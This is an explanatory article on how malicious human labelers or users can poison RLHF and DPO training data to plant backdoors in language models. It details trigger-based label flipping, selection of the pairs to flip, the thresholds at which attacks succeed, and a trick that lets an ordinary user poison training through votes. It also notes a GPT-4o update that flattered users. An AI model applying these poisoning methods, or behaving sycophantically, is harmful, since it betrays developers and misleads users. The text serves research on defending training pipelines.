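# Data poisoning of RLHF by malicious human evaluators

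## What a malicious labeler can do to RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgments of their output. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers of that kind. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change how the finished model behaves. Labelers, the people who supply the judgments, are well placed to attempt it because the developers who hire them lack an independent way to tell which answer is better.

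*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists poisoning by labelers among RLHF's weaknesses and rates the problem "tractable". Judging that rating requires some understanding of how a false label affects training.

### From label to model

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and then collect preferences from human labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Each labeler ranked four to nine answers to a prompt. Every two answers in a ranking form a preference pair, made up of the prompt, the chosen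 answer and the rejected one, so one task yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. A labeler who ranks nine answers backwards therefore corrupts 36 pairs.

The developer next trains a reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a score *r(x, y)* meant to predict human approval. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that a labeler's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

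$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula. For a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, that means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A label flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$ without changing the text. If the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points above the worse one, the slope of the loss is 0.12 for an honest label and 0.88 for a flipped one, so the flip pushes the scores about seven times as hard, in the wrong direction. Even so, a few flips cannot overturn many honest labels. If a share *p* of the labels on one kind of pair is false and the rest agree, the loss is lowest at a score gap of log((1 − *p*)/*p*). This gap is 2.2 when 10% of the labels are false and 1.1 when 25%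 are, and it reaches zero only when half are. Real reward models generalize from one pair to another, so the arithmetic is only a guide, but it explains why an attacker would look for a kind of pair that no one else labels.

In the final stage the developer trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO nudges the policy toward higher scores while charging it for drifting away from its starting point:

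$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model after SFT, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used at this stage had no human labels. A false label therefore reaches the policy only through the reward model, which scores answers that no labeler has read.

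Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They began with the known solution to the objective above:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities sum to one. (The exponential is bad news if the scores are corrupt. With β at 0.1, half a point of undeserved reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 148, at least for a policy that training has fully optimized.) Solving for *r* expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, *Z(x)* cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

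$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here *h(y)* is the change in an answer's log-probability since SFT.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes RLHF close to ordinary supervised training. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with extra weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks opposite to their labels. Flipped pairs will often be among these. The false label acts directly on the policy, and the developer has no separate reward model to inspect.

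Under either method, a false label is hard to tell from honest disagreement, so a label that contradicts the majority is only weak evidence of bad faith. Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, and that reward models trained on four fifths of the labelers predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy.

### The 2023 claim and its rating

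Casper and colleagues reasoned that RLHF at scale needs many labelers, some of whom may be compromised. The danger is greater when labelers also choose what to say to the model, as they did in research that Anthropic published in 2022, where they could hold conversations on any subject. A labeler with that freedom could write a trigger phrase into some conversations and prefer the harmful answer whenever the phrase appeared. This would create a backdoor, meaning behavior that the model shows only when the trigger is in the prompt.

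Casper and colleagues wrote that "it is unclear how feasible these attacks are" and asked for more research. They drew their supporting evidence from related areas, where other researchers had poisoned instruction tuning, a form of SFT, with very few examples and had shown that an attacker could realistically poison datasets gathered from the web. The analogy to RLHF is loose because in instruction tuning the attacker supplies the text that the model learns to imitate, whereas a labeler in RLHF may only pick between two answers that the model generated. Rando and Tramèr tested the trigger idea experimentally later the same year.

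Casper and colleagues called a problem "tractable" if better methodology could reasonably deal with it inside the RLHF framework, and "fundamental" if a developer could overcome it only with a method that is no longer RLHF. They briefly explained each rating in an appendix. Their explanation for poisoning is a single line that gives the remedy as "improved evaluator selection and quality assurance measures" ("evaluator" is their word for labeler).

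The rating therefore describes where a remedy would lie and does not imply that anyone had one in 2023. Casper and colleagues also called the distinction soft, and they classed labelers' simple mistakes as tractable while granting that nobody can eliminate them. Some remaining mistakes are tolerable because many of them point in different directions and partly cancel. But a poisoner's false labels all push the same way, so if a few are enough, reducing poison without eliminating it may not help much. The one-line reason also assumes that the developer chooses its labelers. Elsewhere in the survey, Casper and colleagues warned that companies would save money by taking feedback from the users of their products and that such data might be poisoned, a problem that evaluator selection would do little to solve.

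### Attackers by degree of access

Researchers have studied RLHF poisoning under very different assumptions about what the attacker can tamper with, and their results mean little without those assumptions. The table lists the studies in order of attacker access, from least to most.

| Attacker | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Own prompts, and votes on the answers | Whether the developer uses the votes, and how much they count |
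| Labeler who only votes | Labels on the assigned pairs | Prompts and answers |
| Labeler who also writes prompts | Labels and prompts, including any trigger | Answers, which the model writes |
| Someone who inserts whole pairs | Prompt, both answers and label | Other people's data, and the training itself |
| Someone who runs the training | All data, the reward model and the algorithm | Almost nothing before release |

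The order at the bottom is debatable, since a user can type anything, including trigger words, and many labelers cannot. The user ranks last because the developer is free to ignore the user's votes. A labeler who only votes cannot introduce a new trigger word, but can reverse the label on every assigned pair that mentions a certain company or religion. If few other labelers see pairs on that subject, the false labels may dominate there. A labeler who writes prompts is in a much better position, because an invented word appears in nobody else's data and all the labels attached to it are the attacker's own. Casper and colleagues described this case, and it was realistic, since the InstructGPT contractors wrote some of the prompts, as well as example answers.

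Published attacks often assume more access than a labeler has. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) criticizes much earlier work for giving the adversary direct access to the entire preference dataset, an assumption that may not hold in practice. Its own attacker is a malicious training platform that searches a customer's data for pairs about hate speech and flips their labels. A labeler could make the same changes but sees only the assigned pairs, while the platform sees all of them and can choose which to flip. In *The Alignment Illusion*, a study of poisoned image generators, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested one attacker who inserts labeled pairs and another who only submits pairs of images for honest labelers to judge. They described access to the labeling workforce as "a stated premise of our threat model, not a verifiable fact", a caveat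 that would apply to most of this literature.

Shi, Liu and colleagues' *BadGPT* (2023) presented the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement learning stage of language model training. It assumes a malicious model provider with "complete control over the training process", who gives the victim a corrupted reward model, so it belongs in the last row of the table. Even so, it regularly appears in discussions of poisoned preference data, and Entezami and Naseh list it among attacks that inject manipulated pairs.

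The experiment used an old model, GPT-2 from 2019, and trained it to state whether a film review was positive or negative. Labels from IMDB, a public set of reviews, stood in for human preferences. The attack corrupted 10% of the training examples (the poisoning rate) and used the meaningless word "cf" as the trigger. The model did what the attacker wanted on 98.37% of test prompts containing the trigger (the attack success rate). Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.64%, against 93.76% without the attack, so ordinary testing would have shown little sign of a problem. No human labelers took part. To match the poisoning rate through false labels alone, an attacker would have needed about four of InstructGPT's 40 contractors to label falsely all the time.

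### Who supplies the judgments now

Laboratories no longer rely on a team of 40. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models of 2025 on public web data, data from labeling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data it generated itself, according to the models' system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), as reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. That list covers training as a whole. For preferences in particular, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 states that Anthropic hires workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policy documents.

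Anthropic disclosed in a risk report of August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had not been running on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and produced about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority of them could converse freely with the models, the arrangement that had worried Casper and colleagues. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors lacked screening that could stop people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It added that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

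A workforce of 50,000 is more likely than a team of 40 to include someone malicious, and in 2026 one of the leading laboratories plainly did not yet have "improved evaluator selection" in place. But the average labeler's share of the data is 2.5% in a team of 40 and only 0.002% in a workforce of 50,000. Because labelers specialize, one person's share of a particular dataset can be far larger than the average.

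Users are the other human source of feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it in April 2025. The update flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it believed the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. This was not an attack, and OpenAI did not blame the votes alone, but it shows that votes from the general public are used to train a widely used model, and that a developer can misjudge their effect and find out only after release.

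AI models also supply some of the data. OpenAI wrote in the same account that "humans or existing models" write the ideal responses it uses for SFT. Rafailov and colleagues describe related research in which a language model labels the preference pairs and people contribute only a written rubric. This removes the labeler and gives more power to whoever writes the rubric. Paid work has also been moving toward writing rubrics. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows contractors at Mercor, a data company that says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. On one project they wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, which gave them more access than voting on responses would. Other workers then reviewed the results. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client",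 so a would-be saboteur might not know whose model they were training.

### Incidents involving labelers

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a labeler deliberately poisoning preference data, but some labelers have committed fraud for pay. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several contractors had lost their work on OpenAI's models because they had used AI tools to do it. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts, according to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026). This kind of fraud can lower the quality of the data, but it does not steer the model toward a goal the worker has chosen.

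A few contractors at Anthropic's vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. An outside tip exposed them in April 2026. The Next Web reports no tampering with training data, but the case shows that people in these jobs can act against the company they are working for.

It is hard to say how much to infer from the lack of a known poisoning case. Labelers may have little reason to try, since they would risk their pay and have no sure way of learning whether they succeeded. But a good backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and the publicly known checks were designed to find other things. OpenAI's contractors faced audits for AI-written work. Anthropic reviewed its eleven months of unfiltered conversations by having a model search what people had typed for harmful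 biology, which would not detect a false preference label.

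## Corrupted reward models and what PPO does with them

A labeler who flips labels at random has very little effect on the reward model. Suppose 75% of the labels on one kind of comparison favor the safe answer, which is close to the rate at which InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the safe answer's fitted score is then 1.10 higher than the alternative's. Flipping 5% of the labels at random lowers the share to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97, so the safe answer still scores well above the alternative.

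No honest labels offset the attacker's on prompts that end with an invented trigger such as "SUDO". If the attacker reverses the choices honest labelers would have made on those prompts, the gap becomes −1.10, however large the rest of the dataset is.

This is a simplification. A real reward model at first treats a prompt with the trigger much like the same prompt without it, so the attacker needs enough examples to teach it the difference. The number needed can only be found by experiment.

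### How few labels corrupt a reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023) ran that experiment in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, using the attack Casper and colleagues had described, in which a labeler plants a trigger. The attacker's goal is a "universal" backdoor, which would unlock harmful answers to any prompt, including prompts on subjects absent from the poisoned data.

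Rando and Tramèr simulated malicious labelers by editing the harmlessness part of a preference dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. In a random share of its roughly 42,500 pairs, they added the trigger "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They fine-tuned the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 and built reward models from the results. They then tested the reward models on about 2,200 other pairs, with and without the trigger. Accuracy in the table is the share of pairs in which the safe answer received the higher score.

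| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The lowest rate corresponds to 212 pairs, which were enough to make the 7B reward model score the harmful answer higher more often than not. (The main text of the paper misprints this rate as 0.05% in one place; the appendix has the correct figure.) Without a trigger, 212 random flips would have moved the gap in the worked example only from 1.10 to 1.09.

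With 5% of the data poisoned, the 7B model's accuracy on triggered prompts was 28.2%. Exactly reversing the clean model's judgments would give 26.7%, which explains why doubling the poisoned share to 10% had almost no further effect. The 7B model's accuracy on prompts without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who tested it on ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong.

The attacker needed no special skill in choosing the trigger or the conversations to poison. Six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign, worked about as well as "SUDO". Rando and Tramèr also tested an attacker who could pick out the most harmful conversations to poison. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, this attacker did slightly worse than one who chose at random. Careful selection helped at 3% but gave no advantage at 5%.

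Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. As the poisoning rate rose, the harmful answer began to score higher even in pairs where the reward model had most strongly favored the safe one. The size of the score matters at the next stage because PPO more strongly reinforces answers with larger rewards.

### What reaches the policy

Rando and Tramèr next used PPO to train policies of both sizes against corrupted 7B reward models. Each policy answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The researchers then deleted the trigger from the prompts, so that it could not affect the scores, and used a reward model trained on clean data to score the answers for harmfulness.

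The universal backdoor appeared only at a poisoning rate of about 5%, ten times the rate that was enough to corrupt the reward model, and it was stronger at 10%. One test prompt asked whether to run over a person blocking a car. With the trigger added, the 13B policy poisoned at 4% replied "Sorry, what was that?", while the one poisoned at 5% said yes. The two model sizes became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate.

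Running a second epoch of PPO, meaning another pass through the prompts, lowered the threshold to 3%, though the resulting backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also lowered it to 3%, but that backdoor worked well only on prompts about murder and carried over poorly to other harmful subjects. Rando and Tramèr called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and thought that 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

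This robustness arises because PPO works by trial and error, so it can reinforce only answers that the policy generates. A policy that SFT has made mostly safe will seldom generate the harmful answer that the corrupted reward model would favor, and the labeler neither writes nor judges answers at this stage. The formula for a fully optimized policy suggests less robustness, because it turns even a small undeserved reward into a large change in the odds of an answer.

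Suppose, for illustration, that the policy writes one answer to each prompt and one answer in a thousand is harmful. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, an epoch contains 212 triggered prompts and will probably yield no harmful answers. At 5%, it contains about 2,100 and yields about two. PPO also rewards safe answers to all the other prompts, and that training affects how the policy responds to triggered prompts too. The penalty for drifting from the SFT model further limits the attack. More poison helps the attacker both by adding triggered prompts and by raising the reward for a harmful answer when the policy produces one.

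Rando and Tramèr also suggested that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to work with labels from people who disagree. That seems a weaker explanation for these results, because the reward model is the part that learns from those noisy labels, and it was easily poisoned.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that the policy's starting behavior matters. The attacker inserts whole preference pairs so that a model will speak well or badly of a target such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. The paper uses best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. The model writes 32 answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, and the model then trains on the chosen answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset.

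It succeeded whenever the model produced the wanted content in more than 5.3% of its samples after SFT. This threshold is unrelated to the 5% poisoning rate. Baumgärtner and colleagues inferred that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably need a clean model that already exceeded the threshold. They had poisoned the SFT data in all these runs, so the inference rests on a correlation. The exact threshold also may not carry over to PPO.

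Models trained without a separate reward model can also learn to prefer an answer but not consistently write it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained by DPO with 10% poisoned pairs learned to assign the poisoned answer a higher probability than the other answer in the pair, but this preference only partly carried over to what they wrote on new prompts.

The 5% threshold also depends on conditions that might not hold for another developer. Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO, as Anthropic had done, so the trigger appeared in the policy's training prompts. A developer who takes the PPO prompts from another source could remove the trigger from that stage. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that nobody checks the labels.

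Those two assumptions favor the attacker, but the study may also have made the attack harder by using preference data with answers from Anthropic's models rather than the LLaMA-2 models under attack. A labeler working on live training could try different prompts and concentrate on the ones that led the target model to give harmful answers.

The trained policies were also poor assistants. In samples that Rando and Tramèr published, models of both sizes poisoned at 10% answered several untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis. Average harmlessness on clean prompts held steady, but an ellipsis counts as harmless. A developer would surely have noticed these answers.

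### Whether the reward model is enough

The main experiments don't show how much of the backdoor came from false labels. Rando and Tramèr also put the poisoned conversations into the SFT data, so their policies had already trained on the harmful answers before PPO began. They say in a footnote that they did this "out of simplicity" and that the attack also works with benign SFT data, but they published no figures for that case. When they poisoned only the SFT data, at rates of 5% and 10%, they found no backdoor that generalized to new prompts and topics. The corrupted reward model was therefore necessary in their setup, but it may not have been sufficient without the poisoned SFT data.

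Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested the two kinds of poison separately and together on Llama-3 8B and on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their SFT data contained 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model refused a harmful request. To poison some of these refusals, they added "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Their SFT poisoning rates are shares of the 4,500 refusals, so a 2% rate means 90 examples, or less than 0.4% of the SFT data.

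For the reward model and PPO, they used the same Anthropic harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr and flipped labels on triggered prompts in the same way. They then read the policies' answers to 250 harmful requests and counted how many complied.

Poisoning 2% of the SFT data gave an attack success rate above 90% before any preference training. PPO with a clean reward model brought this close to zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data, at 5%, also gave a success rate near zero. But when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both datasets, the attack largely succeeded on the larger models. With 5% of the reward data poisoned, poisoning only 0.5% of the SFT data, or about 22 examples, was enough to make Llama-3 8B's answers clearly more harmful when the trigger was present than when it was absent.

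Clean PPO had therefore suppressed the SFT backdoor without erasing it. The two kinds of poison complement each other, since SFT poison makes harmful answers to the trigger more common and a corrupted reward model then rewards them. A developer who tested each stage separately could conclude that both were safe, an error that Sanderson and colleagues call the "single-attacker illusion".

Unlike the larger models, Qwen3 1.7B showed no effect even with 10% of the reward data and 2% of the refusals poisoned, and Sanderson and colleagues describe it as "entirely resistant". However, a caption in their paper attributes a grid of PPO results to this model, even though the combined attack mostly succeeds in that grid. The corresponding grid in the appendix is for Llama-3 8B, so the caption is probably wrong and the first grid probably shows Llama too. If so, the finding that reward poisoning fails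 alone is more informative, because it comes from a model that was vulnerable to the combined attack.

The near-zero result conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's footnote, but differences between the experiments might explain why. Apart from the newer models, the most important difference may be the SFT data. Sanderson and colleagues trained their models on thousands of explicit refusals, which would have left few harmful answers for PPO to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr trained theirs on the answers Anthropic's labelers had preferred. Clean PPO then made those models substantially more harmless, which suggests they still gave some harmful answers after SFT.

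The two studies also tested their models differently. Rando and Tramèr drew their test prompts from the same collection as their preference data. Sanderson and colleagues tested on requests held out from the SFT refusals, so a backdoor learned from preference data had to generalize to a different set of prompts. They also counted compliant answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr looked for a shift in harmfulness scores, which can detect a weaker effect. The choice of measure cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Sanderson and colleagues compared scores too, and for Llama-3 8B the scores of triggered and ordinary answers separated only when both datasets contained poison.

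An experiment on newer models is stronger evidence than a footnote without figures. Until someone publishes results for the benign case, the 5% threshold is best read as applying to an attacker who has also gained access to the SFT data.

That attacker is stronger but not unrealistic, since InstructGPT's contractors both wrote example answers and ranked the model's. It seems to matter that the same attacker, or a coordinated group, reaches both stages. When Sanderson and colleagues used one trigger for SFT and another for the reward model, at rates of 1% and 3%, the first had no measurable effect on Llama's answers after PPO and the second had almost none.

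### Flipping labels without a special trigger

If PPO blocks poison mainly because the policy rarely shows the target behavior, an attack on common behavior should work even with clean SFT data. An earlier experiment in *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) supports this. The attack aimed to make a model write longer answers, which would raise costs for customers who pay by length. Its method, RankPoison, leaves the text unchanged and flips labels in pairs where the longer answer had lost, favoring pairs with a large difference in length and little difference in safety.

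One attack flipped 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset used to train a reward model for LLaMA-7B, whose SFT data was clean. After PPO, the poisoned policy gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73.1% of prompts, where about 50% would mean no effect. Flipping random pairs in which the longer answer had lost produced a figure of 57.1%. The attack increased the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens and the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%. Random flips raised the harmful share more, to 13.7%.

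In another version, Wang and colleagues used the word "How" as a trigger. Answers were longer on 70.2% of prompts that contained it, but the backdoor also affected prompts without it, 54.4% of which got longer answers. Length is an easy target because any policy already produces answers of different lengths. The method assumes that the attacker can search the whole preference dataset, which a labeler normally cannot do.

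In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), members of the same team studied an attacker who flips labels to raise or lower a reward model's score for one target response. On a safety dataset of 30,000 pairs, the best attack achieved 100% success against a LLaMA-7B reward model by flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90. Success meant that the reward model ranked the target above the alternatives, or below them if the attacker wanted to demote it.

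Ninety flips might not be enough to corrupt other reward models. This dataset reused a limited set of prompts and responses, so many near-copies of the target were available to flip. In tasks with simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% with Hopper, a one-legged robot, but only a little over 50% in two other tasks.

Wu and colleagues also ran RLHF with the corrupted language reward model, again using clean SFT data, and here the attack lost little of its strength. The policy chose a randomly selected target response 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and 99% of the time at 5%, compared with less than 1% without an attack.

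These numbers are hard to reconcile with a general claim that PPO protects against reward poisoning. However, they come from a single run, and promoting one response from a repetitive dataset is much easier than making a model obey a trigger on any prompt. A poisoning rate too low to create a universal backdoor may be enough for a narrower goal.

### Adding a DPO stage

Some other combinations of training methods leave a labeler less to corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues excluded group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, because in the form they considered, a fixed rule scores the answers, for instance by checking a mathematical result, and no preference labels are used. But such a rule is hard to write for harmlessness, and GRPO can also use a learned reward model, which would depend on preference labels again.

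One experiment tested a three-stage pipeline, with DPO between SFT and PPO. The attacker poisoned 5% of the reward model's data in every run. When the SFT data was also poisoned but the DPO data was clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and PPO with the corrupted reward model did not restore it. A backdoor introduced through the DPO data survived PPO, whether or not the SFT data was poisoned. Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. An attacker who could poison only the SFT data or the DPO data would therefore do better to choose the DPO data.

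## Poisoning when models learn directly from preferences

Under PPO, a corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only after the policy writes one. In DPO, the harmful answer is already in the preference pair, so each training step on that pair raises its probability relative to the safe answer's, however unlikely the policy was to write it. A labeler who votes for a harmful answer is then in much the same position as someone who writes an example for SFT, except that the labeler still needs a model to generate the harmful answer.

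The resemblance is only partial because the DPO loss depends on the difference between the two answers. Training can therefore also fit a false label by making the safe answer less likely, without making the harmful one likely. This may be why the models in the BenchDoor study learned to prefer poisoned answers but only partly learned to write them.

### Random and selected flips

Sanderson and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same preference data, trigger and label flips for DPO as for PPO. With clean SFT data, PPO resisted a poisoning rate of 5%. Under DPO, random label flips made Qwen3 1.7B comply with 92.8% of triggered harmful requests at a poisoning rate of 1.5%, and with all of them at 2%.

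Poisoning 1% of the DPO pairs was enough for complete success when the attacker also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals in the SFT data. This combined attack used about 425 DPO pairs and 22 SFT examples, or roughly 450 corrupted examples in total, compared with 640 when the attacker poisoned 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone. Sanderson and colleagues describe the combined attack as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the two stages, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. Most of the effect still came from the preference labels. Poisoning 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs gave a success rate of only 60.8%, and poisoning even 4% of the refusals achieved nothing if the DPO data was clean.

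A labeler who corrupts DPO data doesn't need help from an attacker at the SFT stage. In one experiment on Llama-3 8B, one attacker poisoned 1% of the refusals used for SFT and another poisoned 1% of the preference pairs used for DPO, each with a different trigger. A clean reward model scored the policy's answers at 1.14 on average without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's.

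Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, asked whether an attacker could succeed with fewer flipped labels by choosing carefully which ones to flip. They used the same dataset and the same kind of trigger as Rando and Tramèr. To select pairs, they trained a model by DPO on the clean data, then flipped the labels on which that model most strongly agreed with the honest labelers. The DPO loss gives these flips the most weight.

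The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B after five epochs. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers to triggered prompts were on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoning rate | Random flips | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Under DPO, flipping a selected 0.5% of preference labels did about as much damage as flipping a random 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues contrast their 0.5% with the 4% or more that earlier work needed under PPO, but this compares a selected attack with a random one. Selection helped under DPO in this study, whereas Rando and Tramèr had found no consistent benefit from it under PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make such attacks less effective, but they did not test this.

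Their random flips had much less effect at 1% than Sanderson and colleagues' did at 1.5%. The two studies used different models, triggers and measures of harm, so the threshold for random flips under DPO is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1% to 4%.

The result for selected flips also depends on how long the developer trains. At 0.5%, the rating was 2.09 after two epochs, barely above the 1.99 for random flips, and rose with each additional epoch. A lower β, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, made the models more vulnerable.

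An ordinary labeler could not carry out this selection, which requires honest labels for the whole dataset and a model trained on them. Using pairs selected with a different model would be unreliable. The most influential 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B overlapped by 22%, and those for Llama 2 7B barely overlapped with either. A labeler could instead flip the pairs with the most obvious right answers, but nobody seems to have measured how well that approximates the model-based ranking. Without a trigger, even selected flips had to cover about 25% of the data, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical.

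### Differences between models and triggers

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters in eight scenarios, mostly using DPO and always with clean SFT data. In four scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when a trigger appeared. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the chosen answers in 3% of the pairs to include the target term, so this attacker had more access than a labeler who only votes. The other four scenarios were closer to label flipping. In 5% of the pairs, the attacker added a trigger and reversed the preference between two answers that differed in helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following.

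Reversing the order lowered the helpfulness score of triggered answers by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model. It lowered the honesty score by at most 12 points, and by less than one point in some models. Behavior without the trigger hardly changed in either case.

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In the scenarios with inserted names, the trigger raised the frequency of the name by an average of 8 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 78 points in the 14B version. In Llama 2, however, the increase fell from 67 points at 7B to 12 at 13B. These rankings may reflect the choice of trigger as much as the model. In Llama-3 8B, mentions of Tesla rose by only 6 points when the trigger was an ordinary short question, but by 97 when it was "SUDO". A labeler who can write prompts would naturally choose an odd word, so the main results probably understate that attacker's chances.

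Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3 8B and Tesla, with *r* as the poisoning rate, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation predicts Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. This suggests that small doses do little before the effect climbs steeply, which is almost the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. The equations are only a rough guide, since the one for Llama-3 8B and Trump predicts a frequency above 100% at 3%.

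The attack can spread to triggers that were not in the training data. In one experiment, Llama-3 8B was trained on poisoned prompts that gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and clean prompts that gave it as 2022 or 2023. The model also gave unhelpful answers when told that the year was 2026 or 2027. Replacing DPO with another direct method made only a modest difference. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, the average damage was 30 points with DPO and 23 with identity preference optimization (IPO), the most resistant of four alternatives.

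### An attacker who can only prompt and vote

The weakest attacker is an ordinary user, who cannot write the model's answers and may never see one they want to reward. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way around this. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false one when it appears. In the paper's tests, the false statement appeared 43% of the time with GPT-5 and 47% with Qwen2.5 7B, so the user has many chances to upvote it.

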